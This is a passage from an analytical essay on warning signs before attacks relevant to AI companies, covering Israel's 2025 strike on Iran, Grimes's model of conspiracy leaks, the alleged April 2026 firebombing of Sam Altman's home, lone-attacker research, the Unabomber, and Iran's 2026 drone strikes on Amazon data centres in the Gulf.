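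These scientists must all have known that people like them were in danger. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins killed five scientists with reported links to the programme, which was also sabotaged repeatedly, including with Stuxnet. Fereydoun Abbasi survived a car bomb in November 2010, went on to head Iran's atomic energy organisation, and died in the attack of June 2025. He had almost fifteen years of strategic warning but still no way of knowing which night the attack would come.

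Iranian officials told the New York Times that their leaders had prepared for an Israeli attack if nuclear talks with the United States failed, but had not expected one before the next round of talks. That round, the sixth, was due to take place in Oman on 15 June, two days after Israel attacked. There were public signs that an attack might come sooner than Iran's leaders expected. On 11 June the United States began withdrawing some of its diplomats from Iraq. President Donald Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and after the attack he wrote that it was day 61.

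Iran's mistake was reasonable. In Schelling's terms, the United States was using coercion, and someone who makes a threat to get an agreement normally waits for the answer. But Israel was not a party to the talks, and it wanted to destroy as much of the nuclear programme as it could. The meeting in Oman was some evidence of when the Americans might lose patience, but very little evidence of Israel's timetable. Israeli officials later claimed that Washington had only pretended to oppose a strike. If that is true, the talks served as deception, much as Hamas's restraint had before October 2023. Otherwise, Iran misled itself. An AI project negotiating with one government could make the same mistake about that government's ally.

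### How likely is such a secret to leak?

Spider's Web and the Israeli operation show that a state can keep a large plot secret for months or years, though people often dismiss stories of such plots by saying that someone would have talked. Because both operations succeeded, they don't show how often states manage to keep such secrets. Plots that Russian or Iranian security services broke up would give a different impression, as the foiled plots that Dahl collected do for the United States.

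Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on the chance of a leak. He wanted to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has a chance p of giving it away in any one year, whether deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses the remainder, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the average number of fatal leaks per year. He then treats leaks as random events arriving at that rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is

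L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, he took three American scandals and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People | Years | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

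Putting the lowest and highest of these values into the formula gives very different results for large groups, but a small group is likely to keep its secret in both cases.

| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of a leak at the lowest p | At the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 18 months | 0.006% | 0.4% |
| 100 people, 18 months | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 people, 5 years | 18% | 99% |

Grimes preferred the lowest leak rate because he wanted to show that enormous conspiracies fail even on assumptions that favour the conspirators, so a defender who hopes to be warned shouldn't treat 0.06% as a best estimate. But a plot of 100 people would have even odds of leaking within 18 months only if each person's yearly leak rate were about 0.6%, which is 25 times his highest value.

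The formula gives strange results for very large groups because it caps the average number of leaks at one per year. A secret shared by ten million people would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. The cap makes almost no difference for a group of 100.

### Objections to the estimates

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) doubts that anyone can measure p in this way, because Grimes used only conspiracies that had been exposed and nobody can count the others. Grimes's estimate of p could therefore be too high. If only one in ten programmes like PRISM were exposed within six years, instead of one in two, their p would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes admits that this bias may exist but thinks his other choices more than make up for it.

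Another error makes p too low. The PRISM estimate counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though Grimes accepts that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If the true number was 300 (an invented figure), p would be about 100 times higher, and a plot of 100 people would have about a 6% chance of leaking in 18 months. Hagen thinks it may be impossible to measure how many people are in a position to find out about a plot. Because both errors are large, of unknown size and opposite in effect, the model can't give a trustworthy percentage for any particular plot.

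Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observes that the people who exposed these three scandals had not taken part in them. Hagen considers this only a partial objection, because they did work for the institutions concerned. But their motives matter a good deal to a defender. Frederic Whitehurst exposed the problems at the FBI after finding that its laboratory was producing unreliable evidence against defendants. An SBU officer planning to destroy the bombers that attack Ukrainian cities is unlikely to have similar misgivings. Grimes himself expects p to vary with how committed the participants are.

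Leaks can also come too late to help. PRISM stayed secret for about six years and the Tuskegee study for much longer, while Spider's Web needed secrecy for only 18 months. Hagen adds that people may not believe a leak. In the model, any leak ends the conspiracy, but Israel had Hamas's plan for more than a year and did not stop the attack.

### Discovery by people who don't know the secret

Grimes models only leaks from people who know the secret, and says that including discovery by outsiders would make exposure more likely. A country at war can recruit informers, intercept messages, watch suspects and search vehicles, and p includes none of this. The 0.06% is therefore the chance that one of the 100 gives the plan away, and the enemy's chance of finding it could be much higher. In Spider's Web, the customs officers and the driver who looked under the roof nearly exposed the plan without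 knowing anything about it.

One useful result holds despite the objections, because it doesn't depend on the exact value of p. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error in how the model handles groups whose size changes, and he restated the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Under the corrected formula, when p is small and the group is not enormous, the chance of a leak is roughly p multiplied by the number of years each person has known the secret, summed over everyone who has known it.

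Suppose five planners know about an operation for 18 months, a total of 7.5 person-years, and the chance of a leak is proportional to that total. Briefing 100 pilots on the last day adds about 0.3 person-years and raises the chance of a leak by less than 4%. Briefing them at the start would make a leak 21 times as likely as with the planners alone.

Compartmentation therefore protects a large plot partly by delaying when people learn about it. Smaller groups may find this method harder to use than an intelligence service does, because they often cannot hire strangers or set up companies to do the work.

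A large operation still exposes many objects to many people, so a defender has a better chance of hearing from someone who noticed something odd. In Russia, a truck driver did notice something odd, but the only person he is known to have called about it was the man running the plot. An AI project could give its delivery drivers and contractors its own phone number for reporting anything unusual.

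## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and threats from individuals

The operations in Russia and Iran needed planners, smugglers and drivers, any of whom might have revealed the plan. A person acting alone doesn't have to tell anyone, but many lone attackers still talk about their plans, sometimes to strangers on the internet, so somebody could in principle warn the target.

Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same morning. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, so the prosecutors' account of what he did and why remains an allegation.

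### The morning of 10 April

The most detailed account is *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), by the FBI agent who swore out the federal charges. She writes that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and went to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. At about 3:37 a.m. he threw the bottle, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Cameras filmed him, and he ran away. The fire injured nobody.

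At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away. He hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

The first attack could have served as tactical warning of the second. According to the FBI's timeline, OpenAI had 83 minutes to alert its guards. The Associated Press report *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) puts the first attack at about 4 a.m. and the second less than an hour later. Either interval is long enough for a telephone call, but whoever responded at the house would have had to think of the office as the next target.

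The document had three parts. Moreno-Gama put his name on the first, "Your Last Warning", in which he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. In the second, he discussed the risk that AI would drive humanity extinct. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to treat his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself.

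Despite its title, the document gave Altman no warning. The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" covers either outcome, so the author apparently expected people to read the document after the attack. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a version to people at his former college in Texas that day, but Villalobos does not give the time.

The warning makes more sense if it was meant for the other people on the list. Its author wrote that if he was going to urge people to kill, he had to lead by example and show he was sincere. In Schelling's terms, this attacker used brute force against one executive to make a threat against the others credible.

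### The case in court

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard at the house. These charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges. Attempting to damage property with explosives carries five to 20 years. Possessing an unregistered firearm carries up to ten years, and this charge is for the incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm.

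The defendant pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, and his lawyers dispute both the seriousness of the attack and the motive. Diamond Ward, a public defender, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). América TeVé's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, a translated Associated Press story, quotes Ward as saying that the defendant had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with AI's dangers. His parents said he had never hurt anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

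By July, Ward was saying that he had been acutely psychotic at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which offers some defendants treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. At the same hearing, on 8 July, the judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

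### What other people knew beforehand

Moreno-Gama had shared his views with others. About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's online forum on Discord, a group chat platform. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. It told the Associated Press that he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous".

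Longview Investigations, which makes the podcast *The Last Invention*, noticed a Discord post in which Moreno-Gama asked a group whether it would ban him for talking about violence. When a reporter wrote to ask what he meant, he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was alluding to Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested for the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. Moreno-Gama then agreed to a remote interview, which took place in late January, about ten weeks before the attack.

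The remaining signs come from his journey. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reports on records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle.

| When | What happened | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About two years before | He joins PauseAI's forum | Members and moderators |
| By late January 2026 | He asks about a ban for discussing violence, and tells a reporter of his interest in "Luigi-ing" executives | Members of a Discord group, journalists |
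| 6 April | He checks into a hotel in San Francisco | Hotel staff |
| 8 April | A young woman telephones to ask for a late checkout for him, and he spends the night in Redding, in northern California | Staff at two hotels |
| 9 April | He returns to the San Francisco hotel | Hotel staff |
| 10 April | The attack | Cameras and guards |
| 12 April | A housekeeper finds a gun in a room registered to him | Hotel staff, police |

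In June the police were trying to identify the woman, because they thought he might have had help. If she knowingly helped him, at least one more person could have given the plan away. But a request for a late checkout is weak evidence that she knew, since people make such calls for friends without knowing about their crimes.

The forum messages gave a moderator very little to distinguish his words from other angry writing. Someone who asks whether violence is a permitted topic may be planning an attack, but may also want to argue about whether violence is ever justified. Many people with no intention of hurting anyone have strong views on that.

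The remark to the reporter was worse, because he spoke of something he might do himself and indicated both a kind of victim and a way of killing. But he didn't name an executive, city or date, and many people made similar remarks as jokes after Thompson's death. Agreeing to an interview could also have made him look less dangerous, since someone with a real plan would seem to have good reason to avoid journalists.

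In intelligence terms, the remark was a faint strategic warning, since it pointed to a hostile person and a type of target. Tactical evidence existed only from 6 April, when he was in San Francisco, and the hotel staff who could see him there had no reason to connect a guest from Texas with a chat forum. Villalobos describes no threat to Altman or OpenAI before the attack. On this evidence, the journalists had ten weeks' warning, if they could have recognised the remark as a warning, and the target had none.

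### Most attackers tell somebody, but few tell the target

Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who worked with the US Secret Service, studied 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States since 1949 or approached one with a weapon. They report in *Assassination in the United States* (1999) that fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. But many had told a relative, friend or colleague what they intended, or had written about it in a diary.

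*Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, covers 119 people in the United States and Europe who planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone or nearly so. In about 82% of cases other people knew of the attacker's grievance, and in about 64% the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to commit terrorism.

A third study, by the Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, reviewed 173 attacks in American public places between 2016 and 2020 that each harmed at least three people. The researchers judged that nearly two-thirds of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that called for an immediate response. Hindsight may have biased that judgement. The figures for lone terrorists rely partly on the memories of relatives, who may reinterpret an old remark once they know what happened later.

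Like anyone who relies on brute force, an attacker who wants to kill his target only hurts his chances by warning them. But he may have reasons to tell other people. A friend may offer help or admiration, or argue against the attack, and some attackers are undecided enough to want that argument. An attacker who hopes to inspire others also needs them to know why he did it.

People who threaten a target often have aims other than attacking, such as frightening the victim, relieving anger or winning attention. Park Dietz and colleagues (1991) found some evidence for this in threatening and otherwise odd letters to members of Congress. The letter-writers who made threats were less likely than the others to try to meet the member in person. In a companion study of letters to celebrities, threats made no difference to whether the writer tried to meet the celebrity.

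Neither result means a company should ignore threats. People who receive threats tend to take precautions, and police arrest some of the senders, which may prevent attacks that would otherwise appear in the statistics. The studies also mostly concern strangers. A threat from a former colleague who knows the building, the routines and the people may deserve much more weight.

The more serious difficulty for a defender is that people who hear about an attack beforehand may not report it. If 64% of attackers tell someone, half of the people they tell take it seriously, and half of those report it, a warning would precede only 16% of attacks, or about one in six. The two 50% figures are invented, but the journalists' experience suggests why many warnings could go unreported. They had heard a man express an explicit interest in killing executives, but he had no known plan.

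### The Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski, whom the FBI called the Unabomber, told nobody of his plans. He was a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana and believed that industrial technology was destroying human freedom. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23.

Several of Kaczynski's targets worked with computers. In 1982 a package addressed to Patrick Fischer, who headed the computer science department at Vanderbilt University, exploded when his secretary opened it. In 1985 a bomb outside a computer shop in Sacramento killed the owner, Hugh Scrutton. In 1993 a parcel bomb maimed David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Kaczynski had not threatened any of them. His method depended on giving no warning, because nobody who expected a bomb would have opened the parcel.

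His record is also a reason not to take comfort from quiet years. After a witness saw him planting a bomb in Salt Lake City in February 1987, he stopped his attacks for more than six years. But he was alive and free and had not changed his mind, and in June 1993 he resumed with two bombs in the same week, one of them sent to Gelernter.

Most of the threats Ted Kaczynski made were not about the parcel bombs he mailed. In June 1995 he wrote to the San Francisco Chronicle that he would blow up an airliner flying out of Los Angeles. Airports tightened their security, and he then told the New York Times that the threat had been a prank. Anyone who ranked dangers by how explicitly he announced them would have protected the airliner instead of watching for parcels.

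An attempt at coercion gave him away. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay against technology, and the Washington Post printed it that September. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised his ideas and turns of phrase. They passed their suspicions to the FBI, which arrested him in April 1996. His family had long known what he thought about technology but did not know that he was making bombs, so they had nothing to report until they could compare the essay with his letters.

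The research suggests that most lone attackers are more talkative than Kaczynski was. But a defender can't assume that the exceptions are harmless. An attacker disciplined enough to say nothing for 17 years is also likely to be careful to avoid capture, and so to have time for more attacks.

### Counting hostile posters and attackers

None of the three studies of attackers shows how many people voice an intention to attack but never do. For anyone who monitors online posts, that number matters at least as much as the share of attackers who tell someone beforehand. Even if 64% of attackers tell someone of their intention, fewer than 1% of people who voice such an intention may go on to attack.

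Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people post something violent about AI companies in a year, and that two of them will go on to attack. An analyst reads the posts and flags both future attackers and 5% of everyone else, which is better than most real analysts would do. The analyst would still have flagged 502 people, 500 of whom would not attack.

Suppose investigators then interview each of the 502 people, again recognise both attackers, and clear 95% of the harmless people. That leaves 27 people, including the two attackers. At ten hours a case, the interviews would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three investigators working full time for a year. The investigators would then have to decide what to do about the 27 people, most of whom have committed no crime.

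Liferaft, a company that sells online threat monitoring, has reported a sevenfold rise in online threats. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and a count of posts depends on which sites it searches and what it treats as a threat. Even if the rise is real, it does not show that the number of attackers has risen at the same rate. The table shows how the example changes if the number of hostile posters rises sevenfold while the number of attackers stays the same.

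| | 10,000 hostile posters | 70,000 hostile posters |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 2 |
| People the analyst flags | 502 | 3,502 |
| People left after interviews | 27 | 177 |
| Chance that someone left is an attacker | 7% | 1% |
| Hours of interviews | 5,020 | 35,020 |

A rise in angry talk can therefore make attackers harder to find, much as a deceiver does by flooding a target with false signs. If the number of attackers also rose sevenfold, the chance in the fourth row would stay at 7%, but investigators would still have seven times as much work.

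The example also favors monitoring by assuming that both attackers posted, which Kaczynski would not have done, and that the investigator's mistakes are independent of the analyst's. In practice, both may suspect an articulate, furious person who is harmless, or trust an attacker who comes across as polite.

Still, a defender can improve the odds by looking for different evidence. Posts about the evils of AI companies are common, but far fewer people post an executive's home address, ask about the guards or buy fuel and a ticket to San Francisco. Reports from people who know the speaker may also be better than an analyst's reading of a few lines from a pseudonymous account, because relatives and flatmates can compare what someone says now with how he usually talks. Moreno-Gama's parents noticed that his mental health had recently changed, though nothing in their statement suggests they knew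 of a plan.

The harm a mistake would do matters too. Arresting 502 people to stop two would be absurd, but talking politely with all 502 might be reasonable if the two would otherwise kill someone.

### Monitoring critics of AI

The case for monitoring public posts is fairly strong, though limited. The journalists found Moreno-Gama by reading such posts, so a security team might have found him too. Reading them doesn't require breaking into anyone's home or phone. Attackers also rarely threaten their targets directly, so a company that investigates only the threats it receives will miss most of the people it should worry about.

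Some monitoring already happens without the police. PauseAI had flagged one of his messages, and Discord banned him after the attack for "off-platform behavior". But bans do little to prevent violence. A ban in January would have removed his posts from view and might have driven him to a forum where nobody objected to such talk. A moderator who wants to protect a possible victim may do better to keep the person talking and tell someone qualified.

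Civil libertarians have good reasons to object to such a system. Nearly everyone it examines is innocent, and many are engaged in politics. American law also protects much violent-sounding speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court added that to convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show at least that the speaker recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat. Prosecutors would probably have struggled to charge Moreno-Gama for his remark in January, because it named no victim and he made it to a journalist.

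These rulings limit punishment but still let the police read public posts or visit people at home. Such visits can frighten people out of lawful protest, especially if they can't find out why they are on a list or how to get off it. The FBI's rules forbid it to monitor people solely for exercising their constitutional right to free speech. Those rules grew out of abuses that included the bureau's secret campaigns against civil rights and anti-war groups in the 1950s and 1960s.

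A file that a company compiles on its critics for safety would also be useful to its lobbying and legal departments, because the same critics may threaten its reputation and, in rare cases, its staff. Critics of OpenAI were already suspicious of the company. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several non-profit groups that had opposed it. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups, some of which called the subpoenas intimidation.

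The objection is about security as well as rights. Other critics of AI are the people most likely to hear a violent critic talk, and they are less likely to report a threat if they expect the company to use what they say against their movement.

In November 2025, Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, said that one of its members had assaulted another and renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. The group expelled him and told the police. Wired reported that in the same week OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI. Nobody knows whether the expelled member would have attacked, but activists who strongly opposed OpenAI warned about a named person while there was time to act. Nobody is known to have given a similar warning about the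 10 April attack.

A company could encourage such reports by having an outside specialist receive them, keeping them away from its lawyers and lobbyists, and deleting those that lead nowhere. It could also limit its own searches to behaviour, such as publishing home addresses or asking about weapons, and not search for opinions. This would miss some attackers but examine far fewer innocent people, and the base-rate example suggests that a broad search for hostile opinion would find few attackers anyway.

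Physical protection doesn't require identifying the attacker in advance, because a gate works equally well against all 10,000 hostile posters. The bottle thrown at Altman's property burned the top of a gate, and guards confronted the man with the kerosene at OpenAI's doors. But few researchers or junior employees can have guards at home, and Kaczynski's victims included a secretary and a shopkeeper, whom nobody would have thought to protect.

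## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

In 2026, Iran damaged Amazon's data centres without any known prior threat, then publicly threatened other technology companies for months. Similarly, the document that police found on Sam Altman's alleged attacker seems to have been a warning to other executives.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, by a doctoral student of international security, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before.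 AWS hosts advanced AI, including Anthropic's model Claude, but the public does not know what was running in these buildings.

### Threats, strikes and claims

Most of the threats below came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, or from news agencies close to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Earlier public threat to the target? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
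| 28 February | The US and Israel begin bombing Iran | None known against data centres | Undisputed |
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and a nearby strike damages one in Bahrain | None known | AWS confirmed the damage |
| 11 March | The news agency Tasnim lists sites of American technology companies, including Amazon, as targets | A threat in itself | Published list |
| By 24 March | Drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | Yes, 11 March | AWS confirmed the disruption, but not direct damage |
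| 31 March | The IRGC names 18 companies and sets a deadline of 8 p.m. the next day | A threat in itself | Published statement |
| 1 April | A strike damages Amazon's operations in Bahrain | Yes, 11 March | Press reports; Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company |
| 2 April | The IRGC says it has struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Yes, 11 March for both and 31 March for Oracle | For Oracle, only Iran's claim |
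| 3 April | An IRGC spokesman threatens the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi | A threat in itself | Published video |
| 21 July | The IRGC says its cruise missiles have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain | Yes, several | Iran's claim, with some reported satellite evidence |
| 30 November | The press reports a threat by Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council | A threat in itself, repeating one from October | CNN interview |

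AWS has confirmed much of this. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) quotes AWS's 2 March statement that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and fighting the fires caused water damage. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) covers the second disruption. When the Financial Times reported the 1 April strike, Amazon would not comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. But AWS later said that a second group of its Bahrain data centres had been disrupted in April. DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026) reports the Bahraini interior ministry's statement about the fire.

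The claim about Oracle has much weaker support. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reported that nobody could independently verify it and that neither company had immediately commented. Iran had reason to exaggerate and Oracle had reason to keep quiet, but Oracle's customers would probably have noticed damage as bad as Amazon's. A small hit might have escaped attention.

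Iran's claim of 21 July is hard to check because AWS's Bahrain region was already offline. BTW Media notes that AWS's status page showed no new damage. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images did not show how severe it was.

### Could Amazon have seen it coming?

The war was public knowledge by 1 March, so AWS had strategic warning that Iran might attack the UAE. But no public threat or intelligence report from before that morning is known to have singled out data centres. AWS may have received private warnings.

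Someone could have foreseen the danger without a tip-off. Data centres are large, hard to hide and full of exposed cooling equipment, and some writers on deterrence had already predicted strikes on them. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, had co-written a study of infrastructure, including data centres, whose loss would cause trouble worldwide. But when he discussed it with senior officials in many countries, he found that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way", according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The security specialist Lukasz Olejnik says in The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026) that until recently nobody seriously modelled physical attacks on commercial data centres.

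AWS protected its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which work against intruders. Like the planners before Pearl Harbor, the company seems to have prepared for the threat it found familiar.

Tactical warning would have been hard to get in any case. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research organisation in London, leaves open whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander chose the targets. If a junior commander chose them, the plan may have existed for only a few hours, and few people would have known about it. A drone that can hit a data centre can also hit a port or a hotel, so even a spy who watched the crews preparing to launch might not have learned the target.

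AWS could have warned other companies in the Gulf sooner. It first said that "objects" had struck its buildings, and confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting a disruption, according to The Stack. A company that relied on AWS's public statements would have lost a day and a half of warning.

### Deliberate targets or convenient ones?

RUSI's researchers think Iran very probably meant to hit the data centres in the UAE, because its drones were accurate enough and it had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely. They suggest three motives, which may have operated together.

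One motive for the strikes was economic. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and a burning data centre damages their reputation as safe places to invest. These companies also drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so attacking one might put pressure on President Trump.

Iran may also have hoped to disrupt military computing, or to learn whether these sites supported it. The Iranian news agency Fars gave the latter as the reason for hitting Bahrain. RUSI's researchers doubt that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, and think it must have had little confidence that the strikes would have any military effect. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data inside the United States or on its bases.

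The third motive was to bring the war home to ordinary people, whose banking and payment services stopped working.

The Georgia Tech author suggests a simpler explanation, that the data centres may have been targets of opportunity. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and a handful struck data centres, which are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own.

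Counts by ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, give this view some support. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) lists 172 attacks by Iran and its allies on non-military infrastructure in the Gulf states between 28 February and 30 July. Of these, 83 were on oil, gas, power and water facilities, 47 were on airports and ports, and 32 were on other commercial sites, including data centres, factories, financial centres and high-rise buildings. An analyst who had expected Iran to concentrate on oil and ports would have been mostly right but would have missed the danger to Amazon's data centres.

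Iran's repeated attacks in Bahrain suggest deliberate targeting. But they are weak evidence about its intent on the first morning, because by the time of the later attacks Iran had seen how much attention a damaged data centre attracts. Whether Iran wanted a symbol of American business or just an easy target, a defender would take much the same precautions, since the first motive put any well-known company's building at risk and the second any large undefended one.

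### Why Iran announced the later threats

Iran had to make its later threats public because it was using them to coerce the United States, the Gulf states and the companies into changing their behaviour. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Anadolu news agency that Iran was trying to raise costs "to coerce them into ending their operations". Shaimaa Al-Mursi, an Iran specialist interviewed in The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026), thinks Tehran wanted technology companies to lobby Washington to keep their Gulf assets separate from military work.

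The IRGC's statement of 31 March promised retaliation for attacks on Iranian targets and advised the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. The companies could move their staff, but they could not stop the American and Israeli bombing themselves, only complain to people who might. This fits Al-Mursi's reading.

An announced threat can also do damage without an attack. Joe Dominguez, the head of the energy company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). His question would have made little sense before the 1 March strikes on Amazon, which also gave the companies on Iran's later lists a reason to take the threat seriously.

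Stargate UAE is a $30 billion computing cluster that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others are building with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In the video threatening it, the IRGC spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, said that Iran would retaliate against energy and technology sites if the United States acted against its power facilities, according to ChatAI's *Iran Targets $30B AI Data Center in New Threat* (2026). The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The map therefore showed that Iran had done some reconnaissance. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) also argues that the threat was more than rhetoric, because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centres.

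Rezaei's threat is conditional too. In the CNN interview he said that if Trump resumed the war, Iran could strike data centres that American companies were building nearby and start the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026) reported an earlier version on 13 October, in which he warned of attacks on cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region.

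According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, analysts whom CNN consulted thought that large and sustained attacks would seriously harm the Gulf's economies but leave the American one largely unharmed. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, adds that Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks. This offers only limited comfort to a company with a building in Abu Dhabi, because Iran could still have enough drones to destroy it even if Rezaei is wrong about the stock market.

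### Counting the hits

A list of threats helps a defender if the places on it are more likely to be attacked than the places left off. The table compares the three most specific threats with what followed. The count for 11 March comes from *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble’s Pressure Point*, an opinion blog by Johnson that describes about 30 sites belonging to seven companies.

| Threat | Targets named | Confirmed damage or disruption afterwards | Claimed by Iran only |
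|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 7 companies | Amazon | Oracle |
| 31 March | 18 companies | None known | Oracle |
| 3 April | Stargate UAE | None known | None |

The list of 31 March was a poor guide to Iran's targets. According to bne IntelliNews, its 18 companies included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Boeing, JP Morgan and G42, but not Amazon, which Iran hit the next day. Other reports say that the IRGC threatened Amazon as well. Even if Iran did strike Oracle, it hit only one of the 18 companies on bne IntelliNews's list.

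On 11 March a missile hit a Tehran building of the state-owned Bank Sepah, and Iran promised to strike American and Israeli "economic centers and banks" in the region. Two days later a drone slightly damaged a building in Dubai's financial centre, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The drone strike is weak evidence that Iran's threat gave useful warning, because the threat covered so many buildings.

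Past damage was a better guide to later attacks than any of the lists. Drones damaged or disrupted AWS in Bahrain at the start of March, later that month and in April, and Iran claimed another attack there in July. A customer who judged the risk only by where drones had already hit, and not by Iran's statements, would have left Bahrain early.

There are three reasons not to dismiss the threats as bluff. A ceasefire took effect about a week after the deadline for the 18 companies, so Iran had little time to carry out the threats. Air defences may have stopped some attempts, since ACLED records interceptions in 49 of its 172 incidents. And a conditional threat can be shown to be a bluff only if its condition is met.

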